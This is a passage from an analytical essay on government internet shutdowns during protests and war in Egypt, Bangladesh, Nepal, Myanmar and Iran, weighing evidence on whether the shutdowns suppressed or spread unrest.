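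The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated the direct loss from Egypt's shutdown at $18 million a day, or $90 million over five days. Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports that the blocked services made up roughly 3–4% of economic output. CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011) calls the total a minimum because it leaves out losses in tourism, online trade and call centres. Even a loss several times larger would probably not have stopped a government that thought it was fighting for survival.

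### Did the shutdown spread the protests?

Cairo's protests had mostly stayed in and around Tahrir Square until 28 January, when crowds came out all over the city. By 6 pm they had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army.

Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the shutdown helped this happen. He first made the case in a 2011 working paper, quoted in Poynter (2011). In his view, the shutdown drew in people who had been ignoring the unrest, because they too lost phone and internet service. He also argues that it sent people outside to find out what was happening and pushed protesters to improvise local ways of communicating, which decentralized the revolt.

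Hassanpour's theoretical argument extends Granovetter's threshold model. Slee (2011), in a critical reading of the working paper, explains that in this version people respond to how active their network neighbours are, rather than to the crowd as a whole. Hassanpour concludes that a fully connected network can hold a protest back.

A hypothetical example shows how a shutdown can increase protest. In a city of ten neighbourhoods with 100 people each, 60 people will protest whatever happens, and everyone else will join once 20% of the people they can see are protesting. While the networks work, everyone can see that only 6% of the city is protesting, so nobody else joins. Now suppose a shutdown means people can see only their own neighbourhood, and two neighbourhoods have 25 committed protesters each. Participation there is already 25%, so all 200 residents join. The ten committed protesters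 elsewhere bring the total to 210, or 21% of the city. If the government then restores the networks, everyone sees that 21% are protesting, and the rest of the city joins.

If the 60 committed protesters had been spread evenly, with six in each neighbourhood, the shutdown would have changed nothing. In the earlier example, the shutdown hid half of the participants from everyone and held participation at 23%. In the threshold model, a shutdown can therefore help or hurt a protest, depending on where the most determined people are and whom they can still see.

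Hassanpour used dozens of places in Cairo where people had gathered to compare how widely protest was spread before and after the internet cut. He used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in something exposed to an event with the change in something less exposed. This is hard to do well for Egypt because the government cut the internet everywhere at once, leaving no part of the country with normal service for comparison.

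The date is a bigger problem for the claim that the shutdown scattered the protests. 28 January was a Friday, and activists were already preparing to march after the noon prayers. The prayers gathered large groups in mosques all over Cairo at the same hour, where people could see one another. This created common knowledge without phones, and it would have made the protests more scattered even if the internet had worked. The marches of 25 January had also begun in several parts of the city before meeting in Tahrir Square.

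Anger had been growing for three days as police attacked demonstrators. The police then abandoned much of the city on Friday evening, which made it easier to gather almost anywhere. Their withdrawal may explain some of the spread of the protests in the days that followed, but not the crowds that had overwhelmed them that afternoon.

Dainotti and colleagues note that the protests continued and intensified after the internet returned on 2 February. This might suggest that the shutdown had not been keeping people on the streets, but it doesn't settle the matter, because by then the crowds may no longer have depended on whatever had first brought them out. The evidence that the shutdown failed to stop the protests is much stronger than the evidence that it spread them. Mubarak's fall also depended on soldiers not clearing Tahrir Square for him and on strikes that spread in his last days in office.

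### How many companies have to comply

After Egypt's shutdown, Renesys tried to work out which other countries a government could disconnect as easily. It counted the companies in each country with a direct connection to a foreign provider, which is roughly the number of phone calls an official would have to make. Gizmodo's *Could an internet blackout happen in your country*, which reproduced the 2012 results, lists 61 countries with only one or two such companies, among them Syria, Libya, Ethiopia and Myanmar. Gizmodo Australia reported that about 32 countries, including the United States and the Netherlands, had more than 40, and that Renesys thought a rapid national shutdown implausible there.

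The count gives a tiny provider the same weight as a dominant one and misses shared buildings such as the Ramses exchange. *A quarter of world's Internet users rely on infrastructure at high risk* (Patringenaru, 2022) describes a newer study of 75 countries, led by Alexander Gamero-Garrido, that looked at how much each country depends on the few networks that carry its international traffic. In many developing countries, a handful of networks carry most of this traffic, and the state often owns them. Cuba and Sierra Leone came close to depending on a single network.

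Bangladesh was one of the study's encouraging examples. The number of such networks there had grown from two to more than 30 after the government let private companies into the market. But the companies still needed government licences, and two years later Bangladesh shut down its internet.

Researchers also need to look beyond routing announcements to detect a shutdown. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) found that Iran's address blocks stayed visible abroad during nationwide outages, because the authorities blocked traffic without withdrawing the routes.

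### Bangladesh, July and August 2024

In June 2024, a Bangladeshi court restored a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Students saw this as a favour to supporters of Hasina's party and began to protest. On 15 July, members of the party's student wing attacked them, and the first protesters died the next day.

The authorities slowed or cut mobile data around universities, then cut it across the country. The government also closed the universities and ordered students out of their halls of residence, which broke up groups that could have kept organising face to face. On the evening of 18 July fixed-line internet went down too, leaving nearly all of Bangladesh offline. The government imposed a curfew the following night and sent out the army.

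The telecoms minister blamed the outage on protesters, who he said had set fire to a building and damaged internet equipment. After Hasina's fall, an official inquiry found that her government had ordered the shutdown and that the fire had not caused it. The new government had an interest in that conclusion, but a fire in one part of Dhaka could hardly explain why mobile data stayed off nationwide for ten days.

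Ordinary phone calls and text messages continued, though often poorly, and newspapers still printed reports of the dead. The killing was heaviest on 18 and 19 July, as the country lost internet access. Protests then subsided for about a week. The shutdown alone can't explain the lull, because on 21 July the Supreme Court cut the veterans' quota to 5%, which met much of the students' original demand. Still, for a few days the soldiers, curfew, concession and shutdown together seemed to be working.

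The government began restoring fixed-line internet on 23 July and mobile data on 28 July, but kept Facebook and WhatsApp blocked for a few more days. Videos of the shootings now circulated widely. Police had detained six student coordinators, who appeared in a video calling off the protests. Other coordinators told people to continue, saying the police had forced the six to make the video. When the government declared 30 July a day of mourning, its opponents turned their Facebook profile pictures red, many using VPNs to reach the site. The pictures were visible even to strangers, so people could see how many others were on their side.

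By 3 August the students were demanding Hasina's resignation. About 90 people died the next day, one of the deadliest of the uprising, and the government cut mobile data again. The organisers had planned a march on Dhaka for 6 August, but that evening they moved it to 5 August. They could still spread the new date because fixed-line internet, phone calls and television were working. The authorities cut fixed-line internet too on the morning of the march, but this was too late to hide the plan.

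Hundreds of thousands of people defied a curfew to join the march. Army commanders had decided overnight that their soldiers would not fire on civilians, and Hasina left for India by helicopter. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. As in Egypt, the final shutdown came after people knew where to go, and it didn't make soldiers willing to shoot them.

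### Nepal's block of 26 platforms

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered operators to block 26 platforms that had missed a deadline to register with the communications ministry, but it never cut the whole internet. The blocked platforms included Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, X and Signal. TikTok had registered, so it stayed available.

The block came at a bad time for the government, because young Nepalis had spent weeks sharing videos that contrasted the luxurious lives of politicians' children with their own prospects. Millions of Nepalis worked abroad, and their families used the blocked apps to talk to them, so the block gave even people with little interest in politics a reason to complain. TikTok remained available and still carried the videos and the calls to protest.

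On 8 September, thousands of mostly young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Some broke into the grounds, and police opened fire. Nineteen people died that day, nearly all of them in Kathmandu. The government lifted the social media block that night, but the shootings had become a far greater grievance. The next day crowds ignored a curfew and set fire to parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes. Prime Minister Oli resigned that afternoon. More than 70 people died in the unrest, including some in the fires.

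It is hard to say how much of this the block caused. Many protesters said they had come out over corruption, and the demonstrations might have happened without the block. It probably made the first crowd larger, but the decision to shoot did more to bring down the government.

### Why a sudden block can backfire

People in Nepal also rushed to download VPNs, and some tried mesh messaging, which passes messages between phones without an operator. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) gives a better idea of what can follow a sudden block. It examines the day in September 2014 when China blocked Instagram, during large protests in Hong Kong. Instagram had been popular on the mainland until then, and few of its users had reason to use a VPN.

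The researchers collected Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who posted from there after the block must have been evading it. The number of users in the sample fell from about 6,400 a day to 3,400, or 53% of the earlier number. Downloads show that many of these remaining users had only just learned how to evade the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone apps in China.

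A VPN that gives access to Instagram also gives access to every other blocked site. On the day China blocked Instagram, new Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600%, although Twitter had been blocked there since 2009. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but some also began following news outlets and activists, reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia and discussing the Hong Kong protests. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It can happen even when people are not angry at the censor and only want to return to their old habits.

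The block is a more likely cause of the surge than the Hong Kong protests, which could also have made people curious. The protests had been going for two days before the block without much change in mainland Twitter use, and Twitter use in Hong Kong itself didn't jump. However, people who tag their location aren't typical of all users. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) later found, in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, that a crisis can drive evasion too.

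When China blocked Instagram, nearly half of the users in Hobbs and Roberts's sample gave it up, and before the block only a small minority of Chinese internet users evaded censorship at all. Hobbs and Roberts expect censorship to backfire mainly when a government suddenly blocks something that people use every day and can't easily replace. Nepal's block fits that description closely, but it lasted only four days, so new VPN users had little time to become involved in politics. Anger at losing the apps probably mattered more.

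The gateway effect also requires a working connection. When Egypt blocked Twitter on 25 January 2011, activists shared programs to bypass the block. Three days later the government cut the internet altogether, which made the programs useless to nearly everyone.

### Choosing a prime minister on Discord

After Oli resigned, Nepal's army took charge of security and enforced a curfew. Young protesters met on Discord, a chat service that the government had blocked the week before. More than 100,000 people joined a server run by the youth organisation Hami Nepal. They debated who should lead the country, while others followed on live streams.

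On 10 September they held a poll, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for her rulings against corruption, won about half of the roughly 7,700 votes. Representatives of the protesters proposed her in talks with the army and the president. She became interim prime minister on 12 September and called elections for March 2026.

Under a curfew, the protesters could hardly have held such a debate in a square. Discord let them agree on one name within about a day, and those watching could see that others agreed. But only a small fraction of the server's members voted, and they were a tiny fraction of Nepal's 30 million people. Nobody could check who the voters were or whether they were in Nepal. Karki's appointment also needed the consent of the president and the army, who could have ignored the poll.

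## Myanmar since 2021: taking over telephone companies during an armed revolt

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, after Aung San Suu Kyi's party had won a general election. Mass protests and strikes followed, then civil war. Mubarak and Hasina fell within weeks of their shutdowns, but Myanmar's generals were still in power at the end of 2026. They were still fighting armed groups, some of which governed large areas.

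Myanmar had four mobile operators at the time of the coup. The state owned MPT, and the army part-owned Mytel. The other two belonged to foreign companies, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar.

### Soldiers in the data centres

In the early hours of the coup, soldiers entered data centres in Yangon and other cities and ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet. They also snipped wires without knowing what they were cutting, according to accounts in Deccan Herald's *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters*. A source in Reuters' *How Myanmar’s military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021) describes soldiers smashing monitors at one data centre where the staff resisted.

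Poland's planners had used trusted technicians who knew each exchange, but Myanmar's soldiers worked more crudely and cut off services the army could not do without. The outage closed factories and the entire banking system, and the army had to restore the internet by early afternoon, according to Crisis Group's *Myanmar's Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021).

After that, the new military government, or junta, mostly gave the operators orders. Telenor (2021) published a dated list of them. The company had to block Facebook on 4 February and Twitter and Instagram the next day, then shut down its data network on 6 February. The shutdown lasted nearly 30 hours, according to *Myanmar* (2021) by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. From 9 February, orders to block internet addresses arrived almost daily. The list stops on 14 February because, as Telenor's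 *Directives from Myanmar authorities 1 February 2021-25 March 2022* explains, publishing more could have put its staff in serious danger.

The foreign operators could not easily refuse. Four people told Reuters that Telenor and Ooredoo risked losing their licences if their executives kept protesting. Another said everyone knew that soldiers could "just come in with guns and cut the wires". The army also put officers from its Signal Corps in charge of the telecoms regulator and gave the operators lists of activists' and lawyers' phone numbers to block.

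Facebook was harder to coerce because its servers and most of its staff were abroad. It banned the army from the platform on 24 February. Users in Myanmar got round the block on Facebook with VPNs. The most popular news story on the site each day typically drew 50,000 to 80,000 interactions in January, and 300,000 to 400,000 in February. The coup must explain much of the increase, but the figures show that many people could still reach the site.

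### Cutting the internet at night, then all day

From 15 February, the army shut down the internet every night for more than 70 nights, at first from 1 am to 9 am and later only until 6.30 am on weekdays. Crisis Group says the army likely chose these hours because a night-time cut did less damage to business and stopped people from livestreaming police raids. Some of these broadcasts had brought out so many neighbours that the police backed off without making an arrest. During the shutdowns, people could still wake their neighbours by banging pots, but they couldn't summon help from farther away.

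The army then cut mobile data on 15 March, public wi-fi two days later and wireless home connections on 2 April. By one estimate, this left about 600,000 of nearly 25 million internet connections working, and most of those were fibre lines in cities.

Crisis Group found that protests in some regional cities stopped almost immediately after the shutdown because activists couldn't organise them. Activists called a "silent strike" for 24 March and asked everyone to stay indoors, but large crowds marched that day in several towns in the Mandalay and Sagaing regions, apparently because they hadn't heard about it. This is unusually direct evidence that the shutdown disrupted coordination, since the marchers were willing to take risks for the movement but did the opposite of what its organisers had asked.

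It is harder to say how much the shutdown contributed to the general decline in street protest. The security forces had been shooting at demonstrators more readily since late February, and on 27 March they killed more than 100 people, so many protesters would probably have stayed at home even if their phones had worked.

The army may also have wanted to keep its own soldiers uninformed. Most lived on bases with their families, and some reportedly hadn't been allowed out since late January. Without mobile internet, they depended on state television, which they were often required to watch. If Singh is right that soldiers act on what they expect other soldiers to do, keeping soldiers uninformed could have mattered as much as silencing the protesters.

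In mid-April the operators began to allow mobile access to a few approved services, starting with customer accounts and banking apps. Mobile data later returned to much of the country, though the junta kept many sites blocked.

### Local shutdowns during the war

From September 2021, the junta cut mobile data in more than 20 townships, many of them in the north-western regions where armed resistance was growing. Local cuts like these became its usual method. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the #KeepItOn coalition's annual count, lists at least 95 shutdowns in Myanmar in 2025, out of 313 worldwide. This was the most of any country for the second year running. DW's *Myanmar* (2025) gives 85 for 2024.

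The junta imposed 76 of the 95 shutdowns. Access Now's *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026) attributes 11 others to armed groups and local administrations outside the junta's control, three to Thai and Chinese authorities, and five to unknown perpetrators. The count includes some closures of satellite internet terminals. A cut across a region counts as one shutdown, just as a cut in one township does, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were offline. The true number of shutdowns is probably higher, because conflict makes them hard to document.

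In January 2025, local forces cut phone and internet service in Tamu township, near the Indian border, while the army was bombing nearby towns. The shutdown stopped people from warning one another, but an aid worker said they had learned that losing the signal meant an air strike was coming, so they watched their phones and went into underground shelters as soon as it dropped. Shutdowns were also in force when an earthquake killed more than 2,000 people that March, and they hampered the rescue work.

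### Interception equipment and the sale of Telenor Myanmar

The army was preparing to monitor the networks before it seized power. In late 2020, officials at the communications ministry, many of them former officers, pressed operators and internet providers to install interception equipment. The equipment would let the authorities listen to calls, read text messages and locate users without asking the company each time. In December, Telenor, which had been reviewing each request for customer data and rejecting some, warned publicly that the equipment could be misused.

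Data Center Dynamics' *Telenor gets regulatory approval for controversial Myanmar unit sale* reports that after the coup, the junta gave operators until 5 July 2021 to finish installing it. Three days after the deadline, Telenor announced it would sell its Myanmar business to the Lebanese group M1 for $105 million. Telenor later said that staying would have meant activating equipment covered by Norwegian and European sanctions.

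The junta used its power over the sale of Telenor Myanmar to choose a different owner. According to McPherson and Potkin's *Myanmar junta backs Telenor unit sale* (2022), military leaders rejected M1 as sole buyer and privately approved a partnership with a local company, Shwe Byain Phyu. Shwe Byain Phyu had strong ties to the army and was to own 80%, as Myanmar Now's *Military-linked conglomerate set to own 80% of Telenor Myanmar* reported. Dozens of Telenor's employees in Myanmar asked its board to stop the sale. For ten months, the authorities had barred a Norwegian executive from leaving the country.

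Telenor completed the sale of its Myanmar business on 25 March 2022, and the new owners received the call records of more than 18 million customers. According to the news site Mizzima, they also received an interception system that Telenor had installed in 2018 but that nobody had yet activated. Telenor had avoided switching it on, but its departure left three of the four operators with links to the junta.

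Telenor handed customer records to the junta before it left Myanmar. Global Voices' *Norway’s Telenor telecom faces lawsuit for giving user data to Myanmar junta* (2026) describes a class action filed in Norway in April 2026 over the records of at least 1,253 phone numbers, which included call logs, locations and identity numbers. The plaintiffs say Telenor complied with 96% of the junta's requests for data, according to The News International's *Norway telecom giant under fire for alleged role in Myanmar junta crackdown*.

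One of the numbers belonged to Phyo Zeya Thaw, a rapper and member of parliament whom the junta executed in 2022. His widow says his arrest came right after the junta obtained his data. Telenor disputes that its disclosures led to particular abuses, and says its staff risked prison, torture or death if they refused. *Norway announces investigations into telecom Telenor's work with Myanmar junta* (Greig, 2026) reports that Norwegian police opened investigations in September 2026 into possible sanctions violations and complicity in crimes against humanity. The same month, a court allowed the class action to proceed, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*.

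The threat to Telenor's staff was credible, and the company probably couldn't have refused every request safely. The records in this case were ordinary ones that operators keep to run their networks and bill customers, showing who called whom, when and from where. The junta could use them to trace people before it had a working interception system at every operator.

### Matching phones to people

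Myanmar's elected government had made it easier to identify phone users. In 2020 it required everyone to re-register their SIM cards with an identity document and limited each person to two. Officials reportedly deactivated more than 34 million cards. Digital-rights groups warned of abuse, but the government didn't seem to expect the army to return to power.

Registration did not immediately give the junta a complete surveillance system. In April 2021, a member of the police team that monitored social media told Crisis Group that the team had no technology for matching Facebook users with home addresses. It used informers, some of whom had joined private Facebook groups, and records from local administrators. Police also stopped people in the street and searched their phones. Crisis Group's sources thought the lack of central databases would limit what the army could do with AI. Registration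 and operators' records could help fill that gap.

On 1 January 2025, the junta issued a cybersecurity law that made it a crime to set up or provide a VPN service without permission. The law also required large platforms to register and keep users' data for up to three years. The junta had circulated a draft with similar data rules just after the coup but shelved it when businesses and activists objected. By 2025 it had Chinese filtering equipment to help enforce its restrictions.

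### Strikes that couldn't keep the network on

On 2 February 2021, medical workers used Facebook to start a civil disobedience movement whose members refused to work for the junta. So many bank employees joined that most private bank branches closed for weeks. Some staff at MPT, the state telephone company, also stopped work.

The strikes badly damaged the economy, but they didn't bring down the junta, whereas the general strike of 1920 had brought down Kapp. They also didn't stop the junta from shutting down the internet. As in Poland, staff shortages mattered more when the army wanted finer control. Crisis Group expected the junta to have great difficulty recruiting private-sector engineers for a more sophisticated censorship system, because so many people refused to work with the regime.

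### Armed groups under blackout

The Arakan Army, which fights for autonomy for the Rakhine people of western Myanmar, had faced an internet blackout before the coup. Its leaders, based about 1,000 km from Rakhine State, used social media to win followers there. After fighting escalated in January 2019, the group used ordinary messaging apps to direct its fighters and to learn from civilians where government troops were. That June, at the military's request, the elected government cut mobile internet in eight Rakhine townships and one in neighbouring Chin State.

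Crisis Group judged the blackout mostly effective for Myanmar's army. The Arakan Army could no longer use apps to run operations in most of its territory, which was probably one reason it staged fewer large offensives. But the group bought more satellite phones, and its supporters passed on information by ordinary calls and texts, which still worked. A Rakhine activist said the blackout served as propaganda for the group.

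After the 2021 coup, many protesters took up arms in groups called People's Defence Forces. They could train with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades and already had territory, commanders and radios. Near the Thai and Chinese borders, people could also use foreign SIM cards on networks the junta didn't control.

On 27 October 2023, the Arakan Army and two allies launched a large offensive, named Operation 1027 after the date. They and People's Defence Forces seized large areas, including the northern city of Lashio in 2024 (Mathieson, 2026, *No Letup in Myanmar’s Brutal Civil War*).

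An army needs less public communication than a protest. If 40 units are to attack on the same morning, 40 couriers can deliver the order days in advance, and each commander can assume that the others have received it too. A protest organizer trying to bring 40,000 strangers to a square has no list of people to contact, and each stranger has to be confident that the others will come.

The rebels still depended on communications, so the army attacked their equipment. In September 2026, two fighter jets bombed a communications outpost of the National Unity Government, the main opposition government, and killed five people. In November, the army said it had captured the headquarters of the outpost's command and ten other bases, according to Business Standard's *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases*. Independent journalists couldn't check the claim, though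 nobody had challenged it.

### Arms, borders and Chinese pressure

The army had regained the upper hand by mid-2025. The Associated Press's *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war* (2026) attributes this to tens of thousands of conscripts, rebel infighting and a change in Chinese policy. China had at first tolerated Operation 1027, largely because it was annoyed that the junta had let organised crime flourish near the border. It then cut off arms and ammunition to the rebels and pressed them to stop. Two of the three allies agreed to ceasefires in 2025, and the rebels gave up Lashio. Mathieson adds that the army had become better at using drones and had given local commanders more freedom.

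The Arakan Army kept fighting. Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reported in December that the junta's army was still struggling to advance in Rakhine. In late November, the Kachin Independence Army took an outpost in the north and cut a military supply route, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026).

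Conscription and the loss of Chinese supplies fit the timing of these changes much better than the blackouts do. Myanmar already had more shutdowns than any other country in 2024, when the rebels took Lashio, and the number rose by only about a tenth in 2025, when the army was winning. Rakhine also had one of the world's longest internet blackouts before the coup, yet the Arakan Army became one of the junta's strongest opponents.

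Terrain only partly explains how the resistance survived. Mountains and forests along the borders helped the ethnic armies, but People's Defence Forces also held out in the central lowlands. They had local support there, and the army was fighting on too many fronts to hold every village.

The shutdowns may still have had a military effect. The junta tended to impose them where fighting was heaviest, so comparing townships could make them look useless even if they helped the junta. Nobody knows how much more territory the rebels would have taken in 2023 and 2024 with working phones.

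## Iran from 2019 to 2026: cutting a country off at its international gateway

Iran's government can stop nearly all of the country's international traffic through one state company, whereas soldiers in Myanmar went into data centres and cut wires to stop the internet. Iran did this twice in 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests, and left about 92 million people offline, according to *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026). Service returned slowly and only in part from the middle of the month. The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel started bombing Iran, and lasted until 26 May.

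The large January protests ended within about a week. By then the security forces had killed thousands of people, so the loss of communications was only one possible reason the protests stopped.

### One gateway and a domestic internet

Almost all cable traffic into and out of Iran passes through the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). IPM, a research institute that gave Iran its first connection in the 1990s, still runs a separate and much smaller gateway, mostly for universities. Other operators get their international connections from TIC, so an official who wants to cut the country off doesn't have to persuade each of them.

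Iran has also built a domestic internet, the National Information Network. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, recalls mapping an early version of it in 2012 with the researcher Collin Anderson. Iranian networks were exchanging traffic for addresses that begin with 10, a range that organisations use internally and the public internet doesn't carry. Computers abroad can't connect to a service that has only such an address, but people in Iran can, even when the gateway is closed.

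The domestic network carries banking, government services, shopping, ride-hailing and Iranian messaging apps. Madory, who analyses internet traffic for the monitoring company Kentik, thinks it makes shutdowns less damaging for the government, and so makes the government more willing to order them. The network also gives people a reason to move to apps whose owners answer to the state.

### From withdrawn routes to discarded traffic

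In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices, protests broke out across the country, and the security forces killed hundreds of protesters. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by IODA, a Georgia Institute of Technology project that detects internet outages, found that Iran was almost entirely cut off from the global internet from the evening of 16 November to the morning of the 21st. Most people could still use the domestic network. Iranian providers mainly withdrew their routing announcements, as Egypt's had, but they acted at quite different times and by different methods, so many technicians in many companies must have taken part.

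The government imposed a milder shutdown in 2022, when protests followed the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman the police had detained. It cut off the three main mobile networks from 4 pm until around midnight on 13 consecutive days, about 100 hours in total, according to Filterwatch's *Iran* (2026), a joint analysis by several monitoring groups. Fixed lines stayed on, which spared businesses, and traffic on them rose during the shutdowns as some people switched to them. The protests continued for months.

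During the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's international internet traffic fell by as much as 97%, but the network routes stayed in place. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) traced the false DNS answers, throttling and blocked protocols to a central gateway at the border. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* also found fine-grained restrictions, some of which began before the shutdown and continued after it. Domestic services kept running, and some people still reached the global internet through VPNs. The government said it was defending the country against cyberattacks.

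In 2026, TIC again left the routes in place, so data packets still reached Iran's border, but it discarded nearly all of them at the gateway. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, by Ali Sadeghi Jahromi and Jason Jaskolka of Carleton University, reports that the share of Iran's address blocks that networks announced to the world fell from 85% to 55% in 2019. In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, it stayed between 80% and 88%, which is about normal because Iran never announces the rest.

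The 2022 figure may miss routes withdrawn during the evening curfew, because Jahromi and Jaskolka used routing records from about 3.30 am Iranian time, after the curfew had ended. IODA detected mobile routes disappearing during curfew hours. Iran probably did not stop withdrawing routes entirely until 2025.

Madory thinks the authorities left the routes in place so they could make exceptions, which Egypt's operators couldn't do on networks whose routes they had withdrawn. If TIC is discarding traffic, its engineers can let a bank or a state news agency through by adding its address to a list.

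Discarding traffic at the gateway also means fewer people have to cooperate. Jahromi and Jaskolka compared how many Iranian computers answered a scan from abroad on 7 and 16 January. The number fell by 98.7% at the state telecoms company, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% in mobile networks. Companies acting separately would be unlikely to have produced such similar figures, since their shutdowns in 2019 were uneven.

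### The night of 8 January

The protests began at Tehran's Grand Bazaar on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed. They reached more than 187 cities, according to *Iran's two-wave internet blackout* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

At first the authorities restricted service only in places where people were gathering, such as the bazaar and the university districts. Phones there often showed a connection, but apps wouldn't load. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports signs of this in data from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites. By 4 January, traffic from Iran that looked human had dropped to about 35% of its recent peak, while the share from automated programs had grown. Programs keep retrying on a bad connection after people give up. A public holiday on 2 January may have caused some of the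 drop.

Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, then called on people to protest at 8 pm on Thursday 8 January and again the next evening. Satellite television and social media spread the call for days beforehand.

At 3.12 pm on the Thursday, TIC began to withdraw Iran's routes for IPv6, the newer of the two kinds of internet address. Within minutes, 98.5% of the country's IPv6 address space was gone. Few people can have noticed, because IPv6 carried less than 1% of the traffic entering Iran. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) explains the step as a way to push users onto older IPv4 addresses, which Iran's filtering equipment can monitor better. But TIC cut off IPv4 traffic too five hours later, so the gain seems small. Engineers may instead have been closing a route they could not filter well.

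Traffic began to fall steeply at 8 pm, the hour Pahlavi had named, and reached almost nothing at 10.15 pm. At 10.30 pm TIC disconnected from several foreign networks, including Russia's Rostelecom, though most of Iran's IPv4 routes survived through its other links.

The authorities also cut the domestic network, text messages, mobile calls and landlines, which they had not done in 2019 or 2025. They even cut off "white SIMs", the SIM cards that give officials and other favoured people unfiltered access. IODA reports that people could sometimes still make landline calls.

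Project Ainita, a group that monitors Iran's networks, took the loss of the domestic network and the white SIMs in January as a sign that officials had rushed. Filterwatch instead describes a deliberate choice to contain information at any economic cost. In the war that began in February, the government had more time to prepare and kept the domestic network running. This fits Project Ainita's explanation, but officials may also have feared an uprising more than air strikes and thought it justified a wider cut.

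The domestic cut was probably either incomplete or shorter than the whole shutdown. Filterwatch reports that during the shutdown, hundreds of thousands of people sent messages through an app that ran on servers inside Iran, which volunteers helped set up. Others got online through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals. Probes from abroad stop at the gateway, so nobody outside could measure the domestic network, and what is known about it comes from people in the country.

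Iran's Supreme National Security Council gave TIC the shutdown order, according to Filterwatch. Even with a central gateway, mobile operators were still needed to turn off mobile service. The authorities removed Alireza Rafiei, the head of the mobile operator Irancell. The press reported that he had resisted the shutdown, but industry insiders told Filterwatch that he had disagreed only about how to carry it out. His replacement had close ties to the defence ministry.

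### The killings and the end of the protests

Large crowds came out on 8 and 9 January despite the shutdown. Security forces fired live ammunition at them in many cities, and most of the deaths appear to have occurred on those two nights.

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of about ten. Iran's government announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces. HRANA, a US-based rights group, had confirmed more than 7,000 by February and was still checking thousands of other cases. Officials in Iran's health ministry told Time magazine that as many as 30,000 people might have died on 8 and 9 January alone. The government had reason to give a low figure, HRANA could count only documented deaths, and nobody outside could check the officials' estimate. In late May, OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) still gave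 no figures more precise than "thousands" killed and tens of thousands detained.

The blackout is one reason the range is so wide. Witnesses couldn't send videos, families couldn't easily compare accounts, and rights groups lost touch with their contacts.

Street protests shrank quickly after 9 January, and by the middle of the month the large ones had stopped. The government stayed in power.

### What the blackout added to the shooting

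The shutdown on 8 January did little to keep people at home. They already knew when to protest, and they could meet in their own neighbourhoods. Like the march on Dhaka in 2024, the protest went ahead because its organisers had spread the plan before the government cut the networks.

The shutdown probably did more harm on the days that followed. People who had seen others shot in their street had to decide whether to go back, with little way of knowing what other districts and cities would do. Organisers could hardly agree on a new date, let alone make it common knowledge. Satellite television could still reach many homes, but viewers couldn't reply, and its journalists had lost most of their sources.

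Killing on this scale could have ended the protests without any shutdown. In the threshold model's invented city, participation stops at 23% if half the protesters are hidden from others, and also if fear doubles everyone's threshold. With both, it stops at 14%. The shooting might also keep most of the boldest people at home, so that only 2% of the city, rather than 10%, will protest regardless of what others do. In that case the shutdown makes little difference, because participation settles at about 5% with working networks and 3% without them. The model leaves out anger at the killings, which might have brought more people out if they had heard about the killings sooner.

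In Iran, the effect of shutdowns on protests can't be separated from the effect of shooting protesters. The government cut nearly all internet access in 2019 and January 2026, and killed many people within days. In 2022 it cut mobile networks for only part of the day and killed several hundred people over months. Those protests lasted far longer. Since the harshest shutdowns coincided with the most concentrated shooting, either could explain why the 2019 and 2026 protests ended sooner.

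The weeks after the January shutdown are more informative. Text messaging returned in mid-January, and many international connections were back by the end of the month. Students protested at several universities in late February, but crowds like those of 8 January did not reappear before the war began. People had more ways to organise than during the blackout, though far fewer than before it, and most stayed off the streets. This suggests that fear and arrests deterred protest more than the communications restrictions did. The weak response to Solidarity's strike call of November 1982 suggests much the same about Poland.

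The blackout may also have made the shooting easier to order, because commanders who expect no footage to get out have less to fear from foreign governments, courts or their own side. Prakash describes fears at the time that the real toll was far higher than the published estimates. The effect on commanders is hard to test, because nobody knows what they would have ordered with the networks on. Iran's security forces were willing to shoot, while soldiers in Egypt and Bangladesh were not at the decisive moment. That difference probably matters more to the outcome than how thoroughly each government cut communications.

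### Access by list

The government reconnected people in stages. Text messages came back on 15 and 16 January, along with internet access for newsrooms and some businesses. Domestic platforms followed around the 17th, starting with accounts the authorities had verified. Google Search began working again on 17 and 18 January, while almost all other foreign services remained inaccessible.

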